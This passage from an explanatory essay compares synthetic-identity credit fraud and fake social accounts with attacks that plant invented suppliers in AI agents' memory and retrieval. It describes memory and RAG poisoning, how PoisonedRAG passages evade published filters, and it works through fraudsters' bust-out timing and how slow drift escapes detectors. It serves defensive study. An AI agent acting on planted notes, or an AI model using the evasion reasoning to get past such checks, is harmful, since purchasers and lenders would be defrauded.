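More poison doesn't always help the attacker, either. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested a system in which one model classifies software as harmful or harmless and another picks out the most unusual samples for people to inspect. A malicious program had to get past both to succeed. Adding more poisoned samples sometimes lowered the success rate, because the second model had to tell all those samples apart and ended up placing them further from ordinary software. The researchers planted all the samples in one round of retraining, so the result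 is limited evidence about slow attacks, but it suggests that an attacker can't assume repetition helps.

### Catching slow drift

The simplest remedy is to keep a second baseline that never changes. If the accounts software also compares each invoice with the original $10,000, padding that grows by just under $150 a week sets off the alarm in week 21, and padding that grows by $50 a week does so in week 61.

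A cumulative-sum test, which dates from 1954, is faster because it adds up small excesses. Each week the software calculates how far the invoice exceeds $10,000, subtracts an allowance of, say, $500 for ordinary variation, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes $5,000. Without random variation, it would catch the faster padding in week 12 and the slower in week 24. A supplier who stops at less than $500 above the original price escapes detection but gains little.

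The test helps even with a learning baseline. Padding of $50 a week holds the gap at about $1,000, which is too small to trigger the original alarm but adds $500 to the running total every week. To escape detection indefinitely, the supplier now has to keep the gap below $500, which means padding by less than $25 a week instead of $150.

These methods also raise alarms when invoices change for legitimate reasons. Suppose the factory doubles its orders, and honest invoices jump to $20,000. If the learning baseline includes flagged invoices in its updates, it raises 24 weekly alarms before it catches up. At a lower update rate of 0.01, which would limit undetected padding to $30 a week, it raises 120. The fixed reference and the cumulative-sum test keep raising alarms until someone resets them. A reset is also an opportunity for fraud, because the person who approves it must decide whether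 the new level is honest, and a dishonest supplier will probably offer an explanation for the increase.

Leaving flagged data out of the updates, as in the network experiments, still lets an attacker shift the baseline slowly. It also prevents the baseline from ever adjusting to a legitimate change that happens suddenly.

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) shows how common false alarms can be. Hong trained four simulated robots, along with a model that predicted what each robot's sensors would show next, and then gradually corrupted some of the readings. Detectors compared the prediction errors with those from a clean period at the start of each run. They almost never raised an alarm when the rate of corruption was below a sharp threshold, and almost always did above it. Cumulative-sum tests, however, raised false alarms in more than 95% of cases with no corruption, because the prediction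 errors wandered even in normal operation and the tests added up these small, harmless deviations.

One of Hong's robots, a one-legged hopper, often fell over before any alarm went off. At one level of corruption, it lasted 25 steps on average, and no detector responded in time. A bank faces a similar problem with a bust-out, since an alarm is of little use once the money is gone.

Hong also reports that no detector caught corruption that swung back and forth around zero, however large the swings. This would help an attacker who could alternate good and bad behaviour. But for one robot, the detectors raised false alarms in 12% to 44% of runs with almost no corruption. That is hard to reconcile with a detection rate of zero for any kind of corruption, so the result needs repeating.

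### What waiting is worth

Synthetic identity fraudsters wait because lenders offer more money to people with longer records. Evading drift detectors is probably not their main reason, since an invented borrower behaves like a good customer from the beginning, so there is no gradual worsening to catch, and the bust-out itself is abrupt.

Waiting also has costs. Someone may discover the false identity, and keeping it going takes money and effort. Roughly,

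expected profit = payoff × chance of surviving until then − upkeep

The table illustrates this with made-up numbers. Each month, the identity costs $50 to maintain and has a 2% chance of being discovered and shut down. The last column assumes a target worth $5,000 regardless of the identity's age.

| Months of ageing | Chance of surviving | Credit available | Expected profit from the lender | Expected profit if the payoff is always $5,000 |
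|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $0 | $0 | $5,000 |
| 6 | 89% | $2,000 | $1,470 | $4,130 |
| 12 | 78% | $6,000 | $4,110 | $3,320 |
| 24 | 62% | $15,000 | $8,040 | $1,880 |
| 36 | 48% | $20,000 | $7,860 | $620 |
| 48 | 38% | $22,000 | $5,940 | −$500 |

The best time to bust out on the lender, among the dates shown, is after 24 months. Waiting another year raises the available credit by a third, but the risk of discovery limits the gain in expected payoff to about $430, less than the $600 in upkeep. If software cut the upkeep to $5 a month, 36 months would be best. Cheap automation may therefore lead some fraudsters to wait longer.

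Lenders have good reason to make newcomers wait. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, showed that some distrust of newcomers is hard to avoid wherever people can change names freely. In their model, players meet at random in each round and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, they get 1 point each, and if both cheat, they get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. Everyone can see the full record of every name, but not who is behind it.

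If names are permanent, everyone can cooperate, because players can punish anyone who cheated in the last round. But if players can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer with a clean record. One way to discourage this is for established players to treat all newcomers poorly for a while, so that a cheat loses something by starting again under a new name. This is sturdier than having everybody stop cooperating for good as soon as anyone cheats, which would let a single troublemaker or mistake ruin the whole system. Honest newcomers are treated poorly too, but Friedman and Resnick proved that when a few players are malicious or make mistakes, no stable arrangement in a large group does substantially better.

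Credit differs from their model, in which the stakes are the same in every round, so cheating once never gains a player much. A lender raises the stakes as the borrower's record gets longer, so the temptation to cheat is greatest when the lender's trust is highest. A fraudster who can make $15,000 from a bust-out has good reason to accept two years of dues.

### Targets that don't require a wait

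The last column of the table better matches the situation of someone attacking an agent's memory. If the agent treats a note saved this morning like one saved two years ago, an older planted note is no more useful to the attacker, and each month of waiting only adds upkeep and the risk of discovery. If the agent's search favours recent notes, waiting is even worse. This fits the experiments in which one email or document was enough to affect an agent's later behaviour.

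This seems to be the main difference between the two settings. Lenders favored applicants with an established credit history, so fraudsters had to build one. Most agents have no equivalent rule, which in that respect makes them easier targets than a bank that rejects every applicant without a history. A developer who looked only for the slow build-up typical of credit fraud would be looking for a tactic that attackers currently have little reason to use.

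Whether or not AI is involved, an attacker's need for patience depends on how the target grants trust. Jia Tan, the invented programmer, had to earn the right to publish releases before planting the XZ backdoor, and an agent with similar rules would also force an attacker to wait. In the *MemoryDojo* experiments, about 50 ordinary conversations already in memory made attacks less effective, somewhat as a large stock of old data slows an attack on a centroid detector. An attacker may need to plant notes repeatedly in an agent like that, though planting several on the same day might work as well as spreading them over a year.

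### Would trusting older records help?

An agent's developer could copy the lenders and make the agent distrust anything new. Suppose the agent will not order from a supplier until 90 days after first saving a record of that supplier. With the same illustrative numbers as before, the attacker's expected profit falls by about 9%, from $5,000 to about $4,560. The actual drop is probably smaller, because the attacker doesn't have to make monthly repayments to keep a note in an agent's memory.

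The delay matters even less to an attacker who works at scale. Someone who invents a new supplier every week waits three months for the first to mature, and then has another ready every week.

Attackers can also buy old accounts. An undated commentary in the Press Herald put the price of a verified social media account created in 2009 at about $900. An agent that judged a supplier by the age of its website or account could be fooled this way. The date when the agent first saved a record is harder to buy or backdate, provided the software stores it where outside content can't change it and keeps it when the agent summarises its notes.

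A waiting period works much better if someone uses the time to check. If the chance of discovery were 20% a month instead of 2%, the same 90-day rule would cut the expected profit to about $2,410. Without checks or other defences, the wait does little more than postpone the loss.

A genuine new supplier would also have to wait 90 days for its first order, which is the social cost that Friedman and Resnick describe. They consider charging an entry fee instead, but it would shut out people who gain little from taking part. They also propose giving each person one permanent identifier per community, which need not reveal who they are. That would stop a cheat from starting again, but someone would have to make sure that nobody gets two.

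Trusting age can backfire when an agent is judging facts rather than companies. The newest address or phone number is often the right one, so an agent that preferred older notes would keep outdated information. It would also keep a false note that had survived long enough, because the correction would be newer and look less trustworthy. Credit bureaus have created the same problem for children whose Social Security numbers fraudsters used first.

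Counting completed deliveries instead of days would make the attack even more expensive, because Pellworth Valves could then build a record only by shipping real valves, presumably bought from someone else. The agent could also limit a new supplier to small orders and raise the limit as deliveries arrived, to keep early losses low. But then the payoff would grow with the length of the record, as it does in credit, and a patient attacker could fill every order for a year, wait for one large prepaid order and disappear.

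## Detecting fabricated entities from their content, behaviour and connections

A drift detector cannot catch a false record that never changes. Other detectors check a record's wording, the behaviour of whoever supplied it, or its links to other records.

### What the words can show

The sentence "Pellworth Valves delivers within a week" is false because the company doesn't exist. If somebody founded Pellworth tomorrow and it delivered within a week, the same sentence would be true. A filter that checks only the text, however sophisticated, can't block the false statement without also blocking the true one, because the text is the same whether or not the company exists.

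Wording can still shift the odds. By Bayes' rule,

odds that a claim is false, given the evidence = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if the claim is false ÷ chance if it is true)

If invented suppliers promised overnight delivery three times as often as real ones, such a promise would triple the odds that a supplier was invented. But attackers choose the wording, and if they copy real companies' pages, the promise will be about as common among invented suppliers as among real ones and will barely change the odds. This would explain why the screening pipeline in Karunanidhi's test, which caught most hidden instructions, rejected none of 360 false memories.

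Useful evidence would probably look different if the claim were false, and the attacker can't easily arrange it. In Pellworth's case, it might be a valve that actually arrived, or a reference from an engineer the purchasing manager already knows. A second web page helps only if someone else wrote it. A model's training can help with well-known subjects such as vaccines, but a model that has no information about Pellworth probably has none about most real valve makers of that size either.

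Published filters often seem to do much better than they should if this argument is right. One reason, reported by Kumar and Sahaym (2026) in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, is that many tests use an attack called PoisonedRAG, whose code puts the user's question, word for word, at the start of every planted passage. Honest documents rarely begin that way, so a filter can catch the passages without assessing what they claim. Of 21 published evaluations of defences, at least eight used passages built like this, and another five used planted text that could be recognised by its length or repetition.

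Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's passages and changed nothing else. About 93% of the passages still came up in searches for their target question. RAGuard, a published filter that Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt, missed 19% of the passages with the question and 76% without it. Another filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability, missed every passage with or without the question, because the passages are fluent English.

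Twelve of the 21 evaluations also left out the false positive rate (the share of genuine documents wrongly flagged) at the setting the filter would use in practice. Without it, a high detection rate means little, because a filter that blocks everything catches every attack. In one setup described in *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), detectors set to flag about 1% of genuine documents caught none of the 18 successful attacks.

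### Comparing documents with each other

When a document shows no sign of fabrication on its own, a filter can compare it with others and discard it if it contradicts the rest. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has a language model answer the user's question separately from each document that a search returns. A second program compares the answers in pairs and marks those that contradict each other. The system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers are all compatible, and breaks ties in favour of documents that the search engine ranked higher.

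Shen and colleagues prove that a planted document becomes very unlikely to get into this set as the number of documents grows, provided the attacker controls no more than a fifth of them and the comparison program rarely makes mistakes. If the program made no mistakes, the attacker would need to control at least half of the documents. The program they use is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one.

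The proof also assumes that honest documents seldom contradict each other, which may not hold for buyers' questions. Suppose an agent finds seven documents on who can replace a valve quickly. Four honest ones recommend four different companies, and three planted ones recommend Pellworth. If the program treats different recommendations as contradictory, the largest compatible set is the three planted documents, even though the attacker wrote fewer than half.

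*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares documents by feeding them one at a time to a separate language model and measuring how each shifts the model's internal state. It discards documents that shift it in an unusual direction. In one test with ten documents, one of them planted, this cut the attack's success rate from 40% to 4%. The five other defences tested left it between 10% and 40%.

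Quan and colleagues suggest that a false claim leaves a trace in the internal state that an attacker can't erase by rewording it. But their filter measures how far a document is from the majority rather than whether it is true, and they acknowledge that not every false document will stand out. When two of the ten documents were planted, the attack succeeded less than 14% of the time. When four or more were planted, the model gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one.

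The results are worse still when the attacker supplies half of the documents or more. Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt the ReliabilityRAG filter and tested it on sets of ten documents per question, five of them planted. It missed between 79% and 100% of the planted text and wrongly rejected between 19% and 53% of the genuine documents. Shen and colleagues' guarantee does not cover an attacker that strong, and a rebuilt filter may not perform as well as the original, so the results are more a measure of performance outside the guarantee than evidence against it.

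TrustRAG, another defence, looks for documents that are suspiciously alike. Kumar and Sahaym ran its original code on the top five search results for 100 questions. Planted passages filled all five places for 86 of the questions. TrustRAG removed nearly all the planted passages, but for 84 questions it left the model with no documents. An empty result is better than a false answer, but it lets an attacker block a search. In a test on medical passages, a rebuilt version of TrustRAG missed none of the planted ones until the researchers padded them with shuffled words to match the length of genuine passages. It then missed 83% of them.

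An agent can also check possible answers by searching again. In *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the model draws a possible answer from each document, then searches for more evidence about each answer, excluding the documents that suggested it. The model weighs the new evidence alongside what it learned in training. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the second search can also return planted documents. For example, someone who has invented a valve maker called Pellworth can expect an agent to search "Is Pellworth reliable?" and publish a page that answers it.

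An attacker who invents a company may get a majority without extra effort, since a search for Pellworth could return five planted pages that agree about everything. These filters are more useful for protecting facts about real companies, because honest documents about those companies can contradict the false ones.

### How synthetic borrowers behave

Banks have long used behaviour to detect fraud, but a model designed to flag a thief's rapid spending is poorly suited to catching a synthetic borrower, who can be a good customer for years.

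The Federal Reserve reported in 2019 that models built for ordinary identity theft failed to flag 85% to 95% of applicants suspected of being synthetic identities. The estimate comes from ID Analytics, a vendor with an interest in showing that lenders' existing tools were inadequate. The suspicions were also unconfirmed, so some of the unflagged applicants may have been real people whom the models correctly passed.

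Still, the conclusion holds even if a fairly large share of the suspected applicants were real people. Suppose ID Analytics suspected 100 applicants of being synthetic and the older models flagged ten of them. If 30 of the other 90 were real, the models still missed 60 of 70 synthetic identities, or 86%. The miss rate would fall to half only if 80 of the 90 were real.

Lenders had not written off about 70% of the likely synthetic accounts. The same paper's inference that these accounts were only temporarily behaving like those of normal customers is less secure. Some may have belonged to normal customers, and others to people who used a false number to escape a bad credit record and intended to pay.

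For example, suppose lenders have written off 280 of 1,000 suspected accounts, and real people default 5% of the time. If 300 of the accounts belong to real people, 15 of the write-offs are theirs, and 62% of the synthetic accounts are still in good standing. If 600 belong to real people, that share falls to 38%. The write-off rate is 28% in both cases, so a lender can't tell from that rate alone how many synthetic customers are still paying their bills.

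Behaviour is a much better guide when the fraud requires conspicuous activity. A spammer on a social network, for example, needs to befriend a lot of strangers. In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) studied fake accounts on Renren, then China's largest social network, with the company's help. Volunteers checked 1,000 fake accounts and 1,000 real ones by hand. People accepted 26% of friend requests from the fake accounts and 79% of those from real users. Flagging accounts that sent more than 40 requests an hour was enough to catch about 70% of the fakes without flagging any real users.

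A simple detector caught 98.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the real users. It looked at how many friend requests an account sent, what share were accepted and whether the account's friends knew each other. Renren began using a version of it in August 2010 and banned about 100,000 accounts with it in six months. In a longer version of the study, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2014) point out that the detector can't catch fakes that lie idle or act like ordinary users until they start to misbehave. Waiting until then might allow a few hours of spam on Renren, but with a synthetic borrower it allows a bust-out.

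### A trust score for sources

*SuperLocalMemory*, the memory system whose developer named the patient attacker as the hardest to detect, also has a defence against one. It keeps a trust score for each agent that writes to a shared memory:

trust = good evidence ÷ (good evidence + bad evidence)

Every agent starts with 2 points of good evidence and 1 of bad, so its first score is 0.67. Consistent entries and accurate recall add good evidence, while contradictory entries, flagged content and sudden bursts of activity add bad. Once the score falls below 0.3, the system stops the agent from writing or deleting anything.

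In a simulation with 200 operations per agent, honest agents reached a score of 0.945, and an agent that wrote false entries from the start fell to 0.048. Another agent behaved well for 100 operations, then began adding contradictory entries. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, so the system would eventually have blocked it. No honest agent fell below the threshold. However, the developer generated all the behaviour artificially, and real agents are likely to behave less consistently.

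However, the score falls slowly, and one false entry is often enough to misdirect an order. If each false entry counts equally, those figures imply that the patient agent could add about 77 before the system blocked it. By the same arithmetic, an agent that behaved well for longer, completing 1,000 good operations first, could add more than 600.

The agent in the simulation was also easier to detect because it contradicted what the memory already held. A note about Pellworth, an invented company, doesn't contradict anything there, so the system could count it as consistent and slightly raise the agent's reputation. A trust score of this kind may still limit the damage from a source that keeps lying about known facts, but the system needs some way to find out that an entry was false.

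### Shared addresses and devices

An invented person who looks ordinary may seem suspicious when compared with other invented people. Each needs an address, a phone number and a device to apply from, and fraudsters save money by reusing them. The Federal Reserve recommends looking for several applications from the same device or internet address, or for different names that share a Social Security number. Another warning sign is a group of authorised users on the same cards who share neither a surname nor a city, since most people add relatives to their accounts.

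Fraudsters can pay to make these links less obvious. The New Jersey ring spread its roughly 7,000 invented people over more than 1,800 addresses, or about four per address, no more than in an ordinary family home. A lender that looked only at how many customers lived at each address would have found little wrong. Checking for unrelated surnames at the same address might have worked better, but it would also have flagged student houses and hostels.

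An agent could look for similar links among suppliers. Pellworth's website, its three enthusiastic customers and the trade directory that lists it might all use the same payment account, or have web addresses registered on the same afternoon. Such links help the agent judge whether the sources are independent, which it needs to know before counting them as corroboration, but they don't show whether any single source is accurate.

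### Spreading trust through a network

The computer scientist John Douceur introduced the term "Sybil attack" in a 2002 paper. He showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. For example, a system could give every user a puzzle that takes a computer an hour to solve, and require all the answers at the same time. This would limit each person to one identity only if nobody had more than one computer.

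Social networks can't rule out fakes this way, but they can look for accounts that few real people have befriended. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, designed a method called SybilRank for this. It begins by dividing a fixed amount of trust among a few accounts that staff have confirmed as real. In each round, every account splits its trust equally among its friends, so that

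an account's new trust = the sum, over its friends, of (friend's trust ÷ friend's number of friends)

If this went on long enough, trust would spread over the whole network in proportion to each account's number of friends, and fakes would have as much trust per friend as real accounts. SybilRank therefore stops early, after a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result. Fakes that befriend only each other receive no trust, because it has to reach them from accounts outside their group.

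Suppose 10,000 real users have 100,000 friendships among themselves, and 1,000 fakes have a total of ten friendships with real users. Once trust has spread among the real users, about 0.005% of it crosses to the fakes in each round. After 13 rounds, the fakes hold less than 0.1% of the trust, although they make up 9% of the accounts. But if each fake befriends 50 real users, about a fifth of the trust crosses in a single round, and the method can no longer separate the two groups.

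Cao and colleagues tried SybilRank on Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with 11 million users. They inspected the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts, and all were fake. Samples from further up suggested that about 90% of the lowest 200,000 were fake, compared with about 5% of the accounts that users had reported. They estimated that staff could find 180,000 fakes in 570 hours with SybilRank, instead of 10,300 hours with user reports.

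Above the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts, the share of fakes dropped to about 50% and then 10%. Cao and colleagues attribute this to fakes that had befriended many real users and so ranked among them. Tuenti kept its total number of fakes confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate what share SybilRank missed.

### Fakes that don't stick together

Yang and colleagues found that most fake accounts on Renren had no links to other fakes. They put the share at over 70% in one part of the paper, but a figure elsewhere implies 80%. The fakes sent friend requests to popular users, who tend to accept strangers.

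Even the fakes that had befriended each other had mostly done so by accident. The largest connected group contained 63,541 fakes, with about 135,000 friendships among themselves and 9.8 million, or 73 times as many, with real users. The friendships between fakes began at random points in each account's life, as if the software that looked for popular users had occasionally picked a popular fake. Methods that search for tightly knit groups of fakes would not have found any of these groups.

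The difference from Tuenti is probably partly due to how people joined. Tuenti required an invitation, so every new fake was linked to whoever had invited it, often another fake. Cao and colleagues also point out that SybilRank depends on fakes having few real friends and doesn't require them to have many fake ones. But the fakes on Renren had plenty of real friends, so SybilRank would probably have worked poorly there too.

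Later methods try to account for people who befriend strangers. Íntegro predicts which real users are likely to accept a friend request from a fake account and gives their friendships less weight. Boshmaf (2016) reports that in a trial at Tuenti, it was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank, meaning that a much larger share of the accounts it ranked as suspicious were fake. A tenfold improvement on 90% is impossible, so SybilRank must have been far less precise in parts of this trial than in its own trial. *Íntegro* (2017) notes that attackers can befriend many real users with simple social tricks.

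*Friend or Faux* (2020) introduces SybilEdge, a method that detects new fake accounts from whom they try to befriend and how those people respond. On Facebook, it had a more than 90% chance of ranking a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real user, even when accounts had sent only a few friend requests. Earlier studies often excluded accounts below a minimum age of one to six months, because new users have too few friends to judge. That left new fakes unchecked for longer than the few days someone needs to plant a false supplier.

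These trials on live networks took place between 2011 and about 2020, before language models could keep up friendly conversations for thousands of fake accounts. The survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025) explains that methods such as SybilRank typically rest on the assumption that connected accounts tend to be alike. If software makes it easy for fake accounts to befriend real users, that assumption weakens, and results from 2011 probably overstate how well such methods would work today.

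Fakes with no visible connection may still have to act together. In the 2014 study, Yang and colleagues found that unconnected accounts on Renren were promoting the same spam blogs at similar times. An attacker loses nothing by leaving out friendships between fakes, but coordination is harder to avoid if the scheme needs 500 accounts to recommend the same thing. Pellworth's customers might have different addresses and writing styles but still all discover the company in the same week.

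### Real people who look synthetic

Many signs of a synthetic identity also appear in real people making a new start. The Federal Reserve gives a 40-year-old with a six-month credit file as an example of a suspicious mismatch, but that person may have moved to the United States last year. The paper warns that judging people by the length of their credit history alone could unfairly deny credit to immigrants and to people who have recently left poverty or prison.

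Other signs on the Federal Reserve's list have the same problem. Secured cards, which require a deposit, are useful to fraudsters but also to other people whom ordinary lenders refuse. A Social Security number issued after 2011 is suspicious on an adult's application, but adult immigrants have also received numbers since then. From the middle of 2029, ordinary American 18-year-olds will have such numbers too, which will make the sign much less useful.

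These mistakes add up because real applicants greatly outnumber synthetic ones. Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications, of which 0.7% are synthetic, in the middle of the range that SentiLink reported. Suppose also that its detector is as accurate as the one tested on Renren, which would be very good for credit applications. It catches 98.7% of the synthetic applicants and wrongly flags 0.5% of the real ones:

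| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 691 | 9 | 700 |
| Real | 497 | 98,803 | 99,300 |
| Total | 1,188 | 98,812 | 100,000 |

About 42% of the flagged applicants are real. In the Renren test, where half of the accounts were fake, the same error rates meant fewer than 1% of flagged accounts were real. If the lender's detector wrongly flagged 5% of real applicants instead of 0.5%, it would raise 4,965 false alarms, and only one flag in eight would be correct.

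The average also hides who gets wrongly flagged. Suppose 10,000 of the real applicants have short histories and account for 400 of the 497 false alarms. Their false positive rate is 4%, while everybody else's is about 0.1%. If a lender reported only the overall 0.5%, the problem would seem negligible, even though applicants with short histories, such as recent immigrants, would be nearly 40 times as likely as other applicants to be wrongly flagged.

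How much harm this does depends on what the lender does next. Tuenti's staff looked at suspicious accounts before closing them, and Cao and colleagues designed SybilRank to rank accounts for people to inspect because they expected automatic decisions to penalise too many real users. A lender could similarly ask the 1,188 applicants for more proof, which would inconvenience the 497 real people among them, but they could still get a loan.

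If an agent silently drops a doubtful supplier from its list, nobody has the chance to object. A real valve maker that opened last month has a new website, few customers and no history, much like Pellworth, and may never learn why it gets no orders. If the agent asks the purchasing manager instead, she needs a way to tell the two companies apart that doesn't depend on how established they look.

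## Checking identities against official records

Checking an official register, a record kept by the body that issues an identity, can sometimes distinguish a real newcomer from an invented one. Since 2020, American lenders have been able to check online whether a borrower's name, birth date and Social Security number match the records of the Social Security Administration (SSA). A recent immigrant's details match, but a synthetic borrower's usually do not.

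### What eCBSV can and cannot catch

The service is called Electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification, or eCBSV. A lender gets the applicant's consent, which can be a click on an "I agree" button, and sends SSA the name, number and birth date from the application. SSA's computers return a yes or no in real time, with a warning if the number's holder has died. Congress ordered the service in a 2018 law aimed at synthetic identity fraud.

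The check should catch Sam, the imaginary copywriter in the Federal Reserve's example, because his Social Security number belongs to a five-year-old with a different name and birth date. It should also catch numbers that SSA has never issued. Lenders can no longer spot these by eye because SSA assigns numbers at random.

SSA's service can't catch an applicant who has copied all three details correctly, like the man in the Federal Reserve's toolkit who kept the true names and birth dates that went with his purchased numbers. SSA would correctly confirm each match. According to GAO, SSA's user agreement states that the service does not authenticate the number's holder and forbids users to advertise it as identity verification.

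The consent rule doesn't close this gap. The lender collects consent from whoever is applying, and SSA does not independently confirm who that is. A fraudster using a child's number can consent on the child's behalf.

If every lender used eCBSV, some fraudsters would probably switch to using real people's complete details. That would raise the cost of an identity from about $1 to at most $30, according to the price list that the Federal Reserve reprinted. One benefit is that a real adult might notice the debt and complain.

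### Why few lenders signed up

The law requires users to pay the full cost of the service. In its September 2024 audit, GAO found that SSA had spent about $62 million by the end of fiscal year 2023 and recovered only 40% of it. SSA had projected 123 direct users and 1.1 billion checks a year, but it got 25 direct users, and 76.8 million checks in fiscal year 2023.

More lenders had access to the service than used it directly, because most direct users were credit bureaus or other companies that run checks for lenders. About 87% of the checks were on behalf of some 946 financial institutions. Even so, 77% of the organisations that had applied to join the pilot were not using the service in any form.

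SSA responded to the shortfall by raising its prices. A company that wanted 7 million checks a year would have paid $276,500 under the December 2019 price list and $4.5 million under the one from July 2023. Several of the 16 industry participants GAO interviewed had cut back on checks, mostly by checking only riskier customers or products. One pointed out that alternatives such as credit reports cost about half as much. But the saving is not worth it for catching synthetic identities, because a credit report may only repeat what the same fraudster wrote on an earlier application.

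Ten of the 16 also complained that SSA answered only yes or no. A "no" might mean fraud, a typing error or a surname changed after marriage. As with other detectors, even a low error rate would produce many false alarms. A lender might check 100,000 applications, 700 of them synthetic. If SSA answered no for 90% of the synthetic applicants and 2% of the real ones (both rates are invented for illustration), the lender would get 630 correct warnings and 1,986 false ones.

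SSA told GAO in 2024 that it did not plan to give more detail. Its matching software tolerates some common typing errors, and officials feared that fraudsters would learn to exploit this. Within months, SSA's *Social Security Announces Cost Reduction and Enhancements Plan* (2025) promised more informative results. When SSA returns a "no", it now identifies the detail that doesn't match, according to its *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service*. That should help a lender tell a changed surname from a birth date that is off by 25 years. But the risk that officials described remains, because if the lender passes the reason on to the applicant, a fraudster can correct that detail and try another bank.

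SSA also cut its fees twice in 2025. SSA's *Notice of Tier Subscription Expansion and Fee Decrease* (2025) announced the first cut in January, when SSA had yet to recover $25.7 million of the $66.5 million total cost. SSA cut fees again in April, by about 25%. Seven million checks now cost $3.2 million, less than in 2023 but still nearly 12 times the 2019 price.

For the lender with 100,000 applications, the annual fee is $98,000. If each successful synthetic borrower costs it $15,000, roughly the average that Auriemma calculated for 2016, the service pays for itself by stopping seven of the 700 that would otherwise have got through. But if each false warning takes $50 of staff time to resolve, together they cost about as much as the fee. A lender might reasonably worry more about false warnings, and about honest customers who give up on a longer application form, than about the fee.

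By 2026, GAO had closed five of the seven recommendations from its audit. In response to one of the five, SSA set performance measures for the service in December 2025. These include system uptime, response times and the volume of checks, but not the yearly change in synthetic identity fraud reported by financial institutions, which GAO had suggested SSA could track. SSA's figures therefore don't show how much fraud the service has prevented in more than six years.

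SSA also told GAO in January 2026 that it planned to open eCBSV to other kinds of organisation by June. SSA's page on the service still lists only financial institutions and companies working for them as eligible, so either the plan has been delayed or the page is out of date.

### When the check fails and the application goes through

The obvious way for the lender in the example to handle its 2,616 failed checks is to ask those applicants for documents. The federal health insurance Marketplace, where Americans can buy subsidised private insurance, works this way. Its software compares each application with records from SSA, the tax authority and other trusted sources. If something doesn't match, the Marketplace is supposed to ask the applicant for proof.

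In October 2024, GAO tested the system by submitting applications for four invented people, two through the Marketplace's website and two by phone with the help of insurance brokers. All four got fully subsidised cover for November and December, and the government paid insurers about $2,350 a month for them. Bagdoyan (2025) presented these early results to Congress on GAO's behalf in *Preliminary Results of Ongoing Work Suggest Fraud Risks*.

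| Application | Proof of identity | Other proof requested | Other proof supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website, first | Fake documents accepted | Income, citizenship | None |
| Website, second | Fake documents accepted | None | None |
| Broker, first | Not requested | Social Security number, income, citizenship | Fake proof of citizenship, accepted |
| Broker, second | Not requested | Social Security number, income, citizenship | None |

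In the two broker cases, GAO used Social Security numbers that SSA had never issued, and the brokers' software correctly flagged them as unverified. Each broker then phoned the Marketplace's call centre, without the applicant on the line, and got the application accepted anyway. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the Marketplace, had started requiring verifiable numbers on such applications that month. The second broker's client later received a notice that the Marketplace had confirmed the client's income from the documents supplied, although GAO had supplied none.

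The deadlines for the missing documents all fell after the end of the year, when the two months of cover were already over. It makes sense to insure people while they look for their papers, because someone who is ill can't wait for a clerk to correct a typing error. But a fraudster who needs only two months of cover can ignore the request for documents.

A larger test for 2025 left more time for the requests to have an effect. GAO used 20 invented applicants, including the original four, and the Marketplace initially approved 19. GAO dropped the other application when the broker stopped responding. The Marketplace later cancelled one applicant's cover because GAO had sent no proof of citizenship. The remaining 18 were still insured in September 2025, at a cost of more than $10,000 a month.

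GAO wrote the applications to probe specific controls and did not draw them at random from real applications or real frauds, so the tests don't show that 90% of false applications succeed, or that any particular share of the Marketplace's customers are invented. GAO's staff may also be better or worse than most fraudsters at getting false applications approved. The tests do show that the controls can fail in several ways, and GAO got similar results between 2014 and 2016, so the problem is old. GAO had not published final results as of July 2026, when its *CMS Needs Stronger Controls to Prevent Unauthorized Actions by Agents and Brokers* (2026) described the investigation as ongoing.

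Bagdoyan also reported that one Social Security number appeared on more than 125 subsidised policies in 2023, which together provided over 71 years of cover. CMS accepts numbers that are already in use so that victims of identity theft can still get insurance. This avoids the harm that credit bureaus do to children by favouring a number's first user, but it also makes stolen numbers easier to reuse.

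In 2026 the government took a much harder line. *Trump administration halts Obamacare enrollment for 760,000, citing suspected fraud* (Williams, 2026) reported the decision in September. By mid-October the administration had reinstated some of those people but had explained little about how it chose whom to remove, according to *After Booting 760K People From ACA Plans, Trump Administration Has Added Some* (Appleby, 2026). It was more open about a separate group. *ACA Subsidies End for 189,000 Duplicate or Deceased Enrollees* (Grossi, 2026) described a 30-day window for disputing the decision, which was also open to anyone wrongly included among the roughly 11,000 listed as dead.

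An AI agent's developer has to make the same choice about failed checks. Suppose the factory's purchasing agent can't find Pellworth Valves, the invented supplier, in a company register and emails the supplier for a registration certificate. If the software approves the order when no reply comes, the order goes out a few days later. A safer design would hold the order until a person had seen the certificate and checked it with the register, and would treat a lookup that crashed like one that found nothing. The manager may still want to override the hold when a valve has broken, but GAO's phone calls suggest that overrides need to be checked too.

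### What a signed credential adds

A name, number and birth date are poor proof of identity because anyone who learns them can repeat them. A signed digital credential is harder for someone else to use. The issuer, such as a driving licence office, puts the holder's details in a file and adds a signature computed with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the issuer's public key. The check fails if a fraudster changes even one letter of the name.

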